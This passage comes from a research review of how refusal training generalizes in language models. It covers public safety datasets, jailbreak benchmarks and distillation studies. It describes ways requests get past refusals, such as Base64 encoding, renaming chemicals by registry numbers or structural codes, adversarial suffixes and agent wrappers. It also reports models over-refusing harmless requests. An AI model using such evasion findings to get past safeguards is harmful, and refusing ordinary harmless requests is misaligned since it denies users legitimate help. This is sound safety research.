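| XSTest | 92.7 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 92.4 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| DoAnythingNow | 45.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 67.7 |
| Average | 75.2 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 88.3 |

Tülu 3 did better than Meta's model on average at both smaller sizes, and the two were almost equal at 405B (86.7 and 86.8). Public refusal data can therefore match a large company's private data, at least on these tests. Leaving the safety data out of the first training stage lowered the 8B model's average safety score at that stage from 93.1 to 74.7, while most of its other skills barely changed.

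However, the tests closely resemble the training data. The WildJailbreak and WildGuard tests come from the same projects as two of Tülu 3's three safety datasets. WildJailbreak's plain harmless requests are also modeled on the categories in XSTest. The WildGuard classifier, which was trained on WildGuardMix, judged all six tests. Lambert and colleagues held back tests for skills such as mathematics and coding, but not for safety.

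HarmBench is more independent, but most of its requests are blunt. It has a category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but Tülu 3's published score combines all subjects. The 8B model's score of 94.7 means it failed to refuse about 17 of 321 requests, and those 17 could be spread evenly across subjects or concentrated in one.

Later training also weakened some of the refusals. After the first stage, the 8B model scored 88.3 on DoAnythingNow, a set of well-known jailbreaks. Preference training lowered this to 69.7, even though it included safety requests, and reinforcement learning on other tasks lowered it to 62.0. The HarmBench score fell much less, from 98.4 to 94.7, so the model mainly lost resistance to jailbreaks.

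Olmo 3 gives further evidence that refusal data alone doesn't determine the result. Both 7B versions learned from public refusals, but the version that answers directly refused 69.1% of the harmful jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak test, compared with 39.0% for the version that reasons first. *Olmo 3* also reports that the two versions scored 88.1 and 79.0 out of 100 on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that Ai2 did not use during development. Their refusals therefore carried over reasonably well to unseen jailbreaks.

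### Plain requests, jailbreaks and quantity

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports more controlled experiments. The researchers trained the Llama 2 7B base model on about 300,000 general examples, after filtering out the refusals they could find. They then trained other versions with different parts of WildJailbreak added. The full mixture had 50,000 examples of each of four kinds: harmful and harmless requests, each in plain words and in the style of a jailbreak.

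The table shows how often each version failed. Lower is better in every column.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbroken harmful requests answered | Plain harmless requests refused | Jailbreak-style harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
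| Jailbreak-style requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests almost eliminated failures on other plain requests, but the model still answered more than half of the jailbroken ones. Those jailbreaks were rewrites of the same sort of plain request the model had learned to refuse, so an unfamiliar subject can't explain the failures. This is good evidence that refusals can depend on the form of a request, but weaker evidence about expert-worded requests, since people write jailbreaks to defeat refusals and most specialists are just using their normal vocabulary.

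Refusals carried over better from jailbreak-style training data to plain harmful requests than from plain data to jailbreaks. A model whose safety data was all jailbreak-style answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests, down from 59.1% with no safety data.

The harmless examples prevented severe over-refusal. Without them, the model refused 54.4% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, because it had seen that style paired only with refusals. If a developer added hazardous chemistry requests but no harmless ones, the model might learn to refuse safe chemistry questions too.

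The older public datasets, which included HH-RLHF and Peking University's SafeRLHF, did not reduce failures on plain requests. The researchers suspect the problem is the answers rather than the requests, because these datasets were designed to show which of two answers is better, and the better one may still be a poor example to imitate. The training mixture also included DoAnythingNow jailbreaks, and the model learned to resist this familiar kind of jailbreak without becoming safer in general. Its failures on the DoAnythingNow test fell from 66.0% to 27.3%.

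The amount of data also mattered. In a smaller series of experiments with 150,000 general examples, adding 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 for the model to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time. All of these experiments used a 2023 model, and a newer one might need fewer examples.

### The same refusal data, different weak spots

Two models trained on identical refusal data can still fail on different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave Tülu 3's safety training to small models from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets. Runs on the same dataset differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The researchers then repeated the safety training with the examples in a different order, which brought the total to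 150 models, and sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

They then measured how closely each pair of models agreed on which prompts worked, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks worked depended far more on chance differences between pretraining runs than on the pretraining data. That data had more influence on how often jailbreaks worked overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation, although the uncertainty is large (12% to 70%). Replacing Tülu 3's safety data with other public data, including BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, barely changed the effect of the pretraining run.

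Chang and colleagues also report that all the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests. Training on public refusal data seems to produce this behavior reliably, even in models with only a billion parameters. But the success of one jailbreak on Tülu 3 doesn't show that the model's refusal data has a corresponding gap, since another model trained on the same data might resist it. Nobody knows whether responses to expert-worded requests vary this much between models, so a test of public data should use several.

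### Tracing unsafe behavior to training examples

The rest of the training data can also weaken refusals. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that do this in Tülu 3's first-stage data. For each of the 939,343 examples, they estimated the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would change a model's weights. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF. They removed the 20% of Tülu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

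Four models were trained on the full dataset, on SafeTulu, and on a version with a random 20% removed. The table shows how often an automated attack succeeded. The attack adds a string of characters to each harmful request and adjusts that string to make the model more likely to comply.

| Model | Full Tülu 3 data | Random 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
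| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu made every model more robust. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, since Qwen's rate fell by about 11 percentage points. For the 8B model, random removal produced almost half of the improvement. SafeTulu also reduced the success rate of a multi-message attack by three to seven percentage points.

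The filter removed about 40% of the WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix examples, twice the overall rate. So many refusal examples are unlikely to have made models less safe. The filter may have flagged them partly because they share harmful subjects with the unsafe answers it was meant to find. Both datasets also contain helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful, and removing those could make a model more cautious. However, Reddy and colleagues print one removed WildJailbreak example that is an ordinary refusal, so the filter removed at least some refusals too. Retraining a model after removing only the flagged safety examples would show whether they contributed to making models less safe.

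The researchers also looked for patterns in the other removed examples. In one mathematics dataset, the filter was 1.71 times as likely to remove examples in which Python code had failed to run. In another dataset, it was 1.74 times as likely to remove simple requests to write a Python function. The researchers suggest that short, direct tasks may teach a model to comply immediately, but stress that these patterns are only suggestive. If the researchers are right, some of a model's unsafe answers may come from the 88% of Tülu 3's examples that have nothing to do with safety.

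### Three ways refusals could generalize

The argument that crude refusal data does not cover expert requests goes back to "mismatched generalization", the idea that models have abilities their safety training did not address. The clearest example from Wei and colleagues used Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read Base64 during pretraining, and it followed encoded requests that it would have refused in English. Wei and colleagues also listed replacing sensitive words with synonyms as an example of mismatched generalization. They concluded that a model's safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as its other abilities.

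A Base64 request looks nothing like ordinary text, while an expert-worded request is usually a normal sentence with some unfamiliar terms. Whether refusals carry over to expert-worded requests depends on what the model learned to react to, and there are at least three possibilities.

Training on public refusal data makes a model more likely to refuse the harmful requests in the dataset. If most of those requests contain words such as "poison" or "bomb", the model can do well in training by linking these words to refusals. It may then refuse requests that contain such words and answer other requests, whether or not they are harmful.

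The model may instead react to topics it recognizes. During pretraining, it sees a chemical's common name, trade name and formula in similar contexts, so it learns to represent them similarly. If it then learns to refuse based on this shared representation, training it to refuse requests that use the common name also works for the other names, even if they never appeared in the refusal data. This fails if the model hasn't learned that two names refer to the same thing, or if the refusal data left out the topic entirely.

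Finally, the model may refuse based on consequences, when an answer would give someone real help in causing harm. To learn this, it probably needs examples that share a topic but differ in consequences, such as a request for help producing a toxin and a request for help treating someone exposed to it. Without such pairs, refusing by topic would work equally well in training.

| What the model reacts to | Harmful request with an unfamiliar technical name | Harmless question with alarming words | Specialist's task that would help cause harm |
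|---|---|---|---|
| Surface words | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Recognized topics | Refuses if it connects the name to a topic it learned to refuse | Answers if the topic is harmless, refuses if it is dangerous | Refuses if the refusal data covered the topic, but also refuses legitimate tasks on it |
| Understood consequences | Refuses if it knows what the substance does | Answers | Refuses, but answers legitimate tasks on the same topic |

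The same model could behave differently in different subjects. It might refuse to write a phishing email based on the harm the email could cause, but refuse requests about poisons only when they name a well-known one.

Many of WildJailbreak's harmless requests contain alarming words and still get a helpful answer, which should discourage a model from relying on surface words. Tülu 3's high XSTest scores suggest that this worked. Its 8B model scored 90.4 after the first stage of training. But when Reddy and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the full data from that stage, it refused 68.6% of the requests in OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. The model may have learned to recognize the kinds of harmless requests in XSTest and WildJailbreak without learning to tell harmless requests from harmful ones more generally.

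### Changing the name of a substance

Chemistry is useful for comparing the three explanations because testers can name the same substance in different ways. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models how to make 282 substances, ranging from harmless compounds to controlled drugs and chemical weapons. They identified each one by its common name, by a registry number and by two codes that describe its structure.

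The form of a substance's name affected how often the models refused, but no form was consistently best at getting past refusals. Compared with one of the structural codes, common names for chemical weapons raised refusals by about 8 percentage points, and registry numbers lowered them by about 7. For substances banned in sport, registry numbers raised refusals by about 15 points. The models seem to have recognized many of the substances however the testers named them, since replacing the names with codes did not eliminate most refusals. It should have done so if the models had reacted only to alarming names.

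These averages may understate the effect of naming, because they include models that refused almost everything or almost nothing. The researchers left out responses in which a model failed to identify the substance or mistook it for another, so the refusal rates don't measure how often a model fails to refuse because it doesn't recognize a name.

The researchers also tested 201 designer drugs, most of them close chemical relatives of controlled substances. They scored each model as follows:

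score = √(share of harmless substances answered × average share of restricted substances refused)

A model scores zero on the test if it refuses everything or answers everything. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored only about 23% on the first part because it refused 95% of requests about harmless substances, as well as almost all requests about restricted ones. The second part replaced the restricted substances with designer drugs. GPT-5.5's score fell from about 85% to 67%, while Claude Fable 5's fell only from 84% to 80%.

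Wang and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized which substances are restricted without understanding why. A model that understood the consequences should also be wary of closely related drugs, so the result is more consistent with recognizing topics than with understanding consequences. But some of the designer drugs are not restricted. GPT-5.5 refused no requests about peptides, a group of unrestricted enhancement drugs, while Fable 5 refused all of them. This difference may only mean that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether models should help with peptides.

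The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash answered almost everything, so it refused too rarely to show what its refusals depend on. The other models all learned from private data. The study therefore shows that refusal training can produce refusals that persist after a change of name, but it doesn't show whether public data is enough.

According to OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), ordinary refusal training works against openly malicious requests but is a poor fit for dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI therefore trained models on whether their answers were safe, instead of on whether a request called for a refusal. It reports better safety on dual-use requests and similar safety on explicitly malicious ones. A dataset containing only harmful requests paired with refusals can't teach a model where a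 partial answer becomes dangerous.

### The missing test of expert-worded requests

No published result shows how often Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 refuses expert-worded chemical, biological and cyber requests, which would be the direct test of public refusal data. The closest published result is Olmo 3's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in these three subjects.

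*Olmo 3* scores WMDP by the share of questions a model gets wrong, so a model that knows less is rated safer. A 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got the highest score in one comparison, 55.9, while the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 42.7. Yet the distilled model refused only 4.5% of the harmful jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak test, far fewer than Olmo 3 did. The WMDP score is almost no evidence of whether either model would refuse a chemist's request for help with a weapon.

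*SafeMol* (2026) trained a model that works with molecules to refuse hazardous scientific requests, but did not add this training to Tülu 3's data. It tested the model by pairing each hazardous molecule with requests for a laboratory procedure and with legitimate tasks, and concludes that the model learned to separate harmful purposes from legitimate ones. This suggests that specialist refusal data can teach more than a list of dangerous molecules. But the model also refused some procedures for harmless molecules, so it may have partly learned to be wary of procedures in general.

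*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) includes a model trained to refuse hazardous biology questions, as a baseline for another method. It measures how far the refusals spread to harmless questions:

refusal selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

If a model refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of harmless ones about virology, its selectivity is 0.75. A model that refuses both equally often scores 0. The researchers apply this kind of check to virology, biology in general and subjects outside science. It would also be a good way to measure the side effects of adding expert-worded requests to public data. But their hazardous questions are exam questions from WMDP, and refusing those is different from refusing a specialist's request for practical help.

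A direct experiment could train two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, one on Tülu 3's data and the other on a modified version. The modified version would replace a few thousand blunt harmful requests with expert-worded ones, and some ordinary harmless requests with harmless specialist questions. Replacing examples instead of adding them would keep the amount of safety data the same. Researchers would then test both models on substances and techniques that appear in neither dataset, and repeat the comparison with other pretrained models.

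If the second model refused many more of the harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, the lack of expert-worded examples would be a real weakness of the public data. If it improved only on requests about substances in its training data, it would have memorized those substances. If the first model already refused most of the harmful requests, its refusals would have generalized better than critics of public data expect.

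Computing power should not be a serious obstacle, since the first training stage for Tülu 3 8B took six hours on 32 GPUs. The researchers would need specialists to write the requests and a better judge than WildGuard, which did poorly on scientific answers.

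## Other causes of the same failures

A model can answer hazardous scientific requests because its refusal data was too crude, because later training weakened refusals that once worked, or because its developer wanted it to answer. Its score can also change with the length of its reasoning, the tools it is given and the filters its host runs. These causes explain different results, and some have large effects.

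### Training after the refusals

The clearest evidence on later training comes from one model tested before and after it. *DeepSeek-R1* confirms that R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so both models share the same pretraining and the same refusal training from Meta. Jiang and colleagues tested both on *SoSBench*, with these violation rates:

| Subject | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Increase (points) |
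|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40.8% | 83.8% | 43.0 |
| Chemistry | 54.0% | 90.4% | 36.4 |
| Medicine | 54.6% | 85.4% | 30.8 |
| Pharmacology | 81.2% | 97.2% | 16.0 |
| Physics | 51.6% | 88.6% | 37.0 |
| Psychology | 44.6% | 81.6% | 37.0 |
| All six | 54.5% | 87.8% | 33.3 |

Meta's refusal data can't explain the increase, because it was the same for both models. The increase makes up more than a third of the derivative's failures, and someone who tested only the derivative could wrongly blame Meta's data for them.

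This is close to a controlled comparison, but the test conditions differed. The derivative could write ten times as much text, and the judge read its reasoning as well as its answer. DeepSeek also changed several things at once. Its distillation examples taught the model to reason at length, were mostly mathematics and code, and had no listed safety category. Training a copy of Llama on the same questions with short answers would help separate these effects. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that the same base models had markedly different safety profiles after different kinds of distillation, so the method seems to matter as well as the further training itself.

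*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two models and scored the final answers separately from the reasoning. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, based on government rules and company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% |
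| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 17.9% | 25.4% |

The derivative did worse on the first four tests even though harmful reasoning did not count against it, so distillation weakened some refusals. But the drop on AIR-Bench, the broadest test, was only 7 points. Within AIR-Bench, Llama was more than 20 points safer on subjects such as security risks, while the derivative was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all their tests, but the derivative did better than Llama on their jailbreak test.

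### Refusals that return without reasoning

Distillation did not erase the ability to refuse, as several of the *SoSBench* researchers had shown in an earlier study, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They sent R1's derivatives the 310 plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT and controlled how much reasoning each model wrote. They let the model reason normally, gave it an empty reasoning section or one fixed sentence of reasoning, or made it continue past the point where it would have stopped. The table shows the share of safe responses.

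| Derivative | Normal | Empty | One sentence | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |

Part of the improvement with empty reasoning comes from scoring, since a model that writes no reasoning can't include anything harmful in it. But scoring can't be the main cause, because skipping the reasoning also eliminated nearly all the harmful answers. Across R1 and its derivatives, 36.5% of normal responses had a harmful answer, while 22.4% combined harmful reasoning with a safe answer.

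The 8B result is surprising because that model started from a pretrained Llama without Meta's refusal training. It must have learned to refuse from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples or from its pretraining text. DeepSeek left the reasoning out of its examples for simple messages such as greetings. If it did the same for refusals, an empty reasoning section would resemble the refusal examples and make a refusal more likely. The *SafeChain* results with empty reasoning cover only harmful requests, so the models may have refused harmless ones too.

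*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar effect in models trained on harmless reasoning tasks. The training made them more compliant, and their written reasoning tended to play down the harm in a request even when the user hadn't used a jailbreak. A small amount of safety training that included written reasoning largely solved the problem.

The *SafeChain* team also trained the 8B derivative on 40,000 requests from WildJailbreak, the public dataset that Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used. They trained one version on short answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and another on answers with written reasoning from R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

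| Training added | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on WildJailbreak | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% |
| Answers with reasoning | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |

Both versions learned from the same requests, so the 36-point difference on StrongREJECT came from the answers, not the wording of the requests. The short answers probably taught the model to skip its reasoning, which would also explain why its coding score fell by more than half.

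These experiments explain much of the distilled models' failure on blunt requests. The models could already refuse such requests, and training on existing public data was enough to make them do so reliably. But StrongREJECT does not test specialist knowledge, so nobody knows whether the same training would have fixed their failures on *SoSBench*.

### Models trained for science

Jiang and colleagues also tested six models that other developers had specialized in scientific subjects, four of them in a subject that *SoSBench* covers. None of the six was especially safe.

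| Model | Specialty | Violation rate, all subjects | Violation rate, own subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | Medicine | 91.5% | 85.6% |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B | Medicine | 75.2% | 68.6% |
| PsychoCounsel 8B | Psychology | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| ChemDFM 8B | Chemistry | 59.3% | 45.4% |

The researchers suggest that specialist training weakened BioMistral's refusals, and that Med-LLaMA3, which started from a pretrained model, never had enough refusal training. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test the models that BioMistral and Med-LLaMA3 were built from. Zephyr 7B, a general-purpose model of BioMistral's size, had a rate of 90.3%. Small models of that generation may therefore have refused poorly in general, and medical training may have had little effect on BioMistral's 91.5%.

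In the last column, three of the four models did better in their own subject than overall, and BioMistral and ChemDFM had their lowest rates there. This also counts against the idea that knowing more about a subject makes a model more dangerous in it.

ShiningValiant2, a science model built on Llama 3.1 70B, allows a better comparison. It handled 31.0% of the chemistry requests and 34.4% of the biology requests safely. Shanghai AI Lab found that Llama 3.1 70B itself refused 51.4% in chemistry and 38.7% in biology. The two teams scored answers differently, but specialist training appears to have weakened refusals in chemistry and changed them little in biology.

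### Visible reasoning and reasoning effort

A model that shows its reasoning can reveal harmful information before it refuses. Zhou and colleagues judged the reasoning of R1 and its 70B derivative separately from the final answers and found that the reasoning was safe 2 to 14 percentage points less often. That gap is smaller than the 23-point effect DeepSeek found on HarmBench.

The effect on *SoSBench* should be smaller, because the researchers instructed the judge to treat a clear final refusal as decisive even if the reasoning before it explored harmful ideas. Harmful reasoning could still lead the judge to mark a vague or evasive answer as a violation, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 33-point difference between Llama 3.3 and its derivative.

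Jiang and colleagues also varied how much four closed models reasoned. More reasoning raised the violation rates of Grok-3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning the judge could see, but slightly lowered those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning was hidden. The researchers infer that longer visible reasoning exposes more harmful content while the final answers become only slightly safer. With two models in each group, the difference could also come from how each company trained its models. Judging the same responses with and without their reasoning would show which explanation is right.

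Reasoning can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's violation rate was 42.7% without reasoning and 14.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 23.7% to 10.6%. But R1's derivatives became safer when they skipped reasoning, so the effect probably depends on whether developers trained a model to consider safety while it reasons. This training also involves refusal data, but the answers in that data matter more here than the vocabulary of the requests.

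### Model size

Larger models are not reliably safer on *SoSBench*. The violation rate of R1's derivatives fell steadily from 94.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 87.8% at 70 billion. Google's Gemma 3 models improved slightly up to 12 billion parameters, then got slightly worse at 27 billion. Jiang and colleagues propose that size helps only when safety training keeps pace with the knowledge a larger model gains.

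They measured neither the amount of safety training nor the growth in knowledge, so their results fit this idea but don't test it. The 70B model was also the only R1 derivative that started with Meta's refusal training, which may explain its lower rate better than its size does. Even if size caused the whole improvement, it was only 7 points for nearly 50 times as many parameters. Size can't explain the much larger differences between models of similar size from different developers.

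Researchers tested a version of Mixtral 8x7B from which training had removed some hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Its violation rate in biology fell from 79.2% to 57.2%, but its overall rate fell only from 80.6% to 77.5%. Removing knowledge can reduce harmful answers in a subject without teaching the model to refuse.

### Research agents

Refusal rates can also change when the model, its training and the questions stay the same. Li and colleagues put three models into two research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and gave them hazardous questions from *SciHazard*. The table shows the share of questions refused.

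| Model | Asked directly | In DeerFlow | In WebThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| o3-mini | 73.2% | 34.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.9% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

R1's overall harm score in WebThinker was 2.520, the highest of any system in the study and nearly double its score when it was asked directly. The score rose because R1 refused far fewer questions. The answers it gave were no more harmful, averaging 2.869 in WebThinker and 2.895 with direct questions.

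Agents don't always refuse fewer questions than standalone models. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research refused 45.0% of the questions, compared with 82.2% for o3, but Gemini Deep Research refused 63.1%, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 58.0%.

Some of the agent results call for caution. Qwen3.5-35B refused 88.3% of harmless questions in DeerFlow, and the answers it did give scored close to the minimum for executability. It may have been failing at the tasks, and the test may have counted some of those failures as refusals. The agents' refusal rates on harmless questions all correspond to whole numbers out of 60, which suggests that Li and colleagues ran the agents on only a sample of the 600 questions.

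Crude wording in R1's refusal data can't explain a 42-point drop on the same kind of question. The data could still be at fault if it contained few examples of refusing in the middle of a search or a plan, and adding specialist vocabulary would not fix that gap. The same effect may have contributed to GLM-5.2's lack of refusals in CAISI's agent tasks, but it can't explain the results on *SoSBench* or FORTRESS, where testers gave the models no tools.

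### Unequal filters

Like CAISI's tests, *DeepSeek-R1* compares closed models with filters to an open-weight model without them. It states that its scores for other companies' models include their external filters, while R1's unfiltered scores reflect only the model's own refusals. Filters can make a large difference, as DeepSeek's own lowered R1's rate of unsafe answers by about 17 points in the in-house test.

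Filters could explain some of the largest gaps between open and closed models. In the cyberattack test by Zhou and colleagues, o3-mini was safe 80.9% of the time and R1 only 7.4%. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see all of the closed model's safety mechanisms. Without a test of o3-mini with any filters removed, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from filters and how much from refusal training.

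A filter does not guarantee a good score. *SafeChain* warns that filters may have inflated its results for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Kimi k1.5, yet on WildJailbreak these models responded safely only 53.2% and 46.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

Filters also don't explain differences between subjects well. Stricter filtering of biology by OpenAI could explain why GPT-5 did much worse in pharmacology than in biology on *SoSBench*, but the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick had a similar gap.

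### Permissive policies

A developer may also want its model to answer. A low refusal rate is not a safety failure if the answers avoid dangerous help.

On *SciHazard*, GPT-5.4 refused few hazardous questions but gave the least harmful answers of any standard model, with an average score of 1.783. These results fit a policy of answering safely. R1's average of 2.895 fits such a policy much less well. The models that refused most, o3 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each declined more than 80% of the questions, but the answers they did give had the two highest harm scores, 3.372 and 3.424.

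DeepSeek's own rules are also evidence that a permissive policy is not the main cause of R1's failures. The company instructs its filter to reject advice on cybercrime and on making weapons, drugs and controlled biochemicals. When R1 gives such advice, it provides help that DeepSeek tries to block on its own service. A permissive policy is a more plausible explanation for GLM-5.2's behavior on ordinary security work, which Z.ai may have intended.

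### The part these causes leave unexplained

Llama 3.3's 54.5% violation rate on *SoSBench* is the hardest result to attribute to anything other than refusal training, because the model had not gone through distillation, wrote no separate reasoning and had no tools. But Meta may have chosen to allow some of the answers, and *SoSBench* raised its rates by selecting requests that small models had answered and by defining harm broadly. The 54.5% is therefore an upper limit on the violation rate that gaps in Meta's refusal data could explain.

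R1 and its derivatives give another clue. The table compares their safe responses on blunt and scientific requests.

| Model | StrongREJECT | *SoSBench* |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 15.1% |

From the smallest model to R1, safety improved by 65 points on blunt requests but only 10 on scientific ones. R1 is the only one of the three models that went through DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Training that consisted mostly of blunt requests would probably produce this pattern.

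A keyword filter could produce the same pattern. *SafeChain* took R1's settings from DeepSeek's official service, and if it also ran the model there, the service's filter could have caught blunt requests and missed scientific ones. This problem doesn't affect the two derivatives, and the larger was 36 points safer than the smaller on blunt requests but only 7 points safer on scientific ones. The tests also used different judges, and *SoSBench* may be so hard that it hides differences between models. But Llama 3.3 responded safely to 45.5% of *SoSBench* requests, so R1 and its derivatives could have scored much higher.
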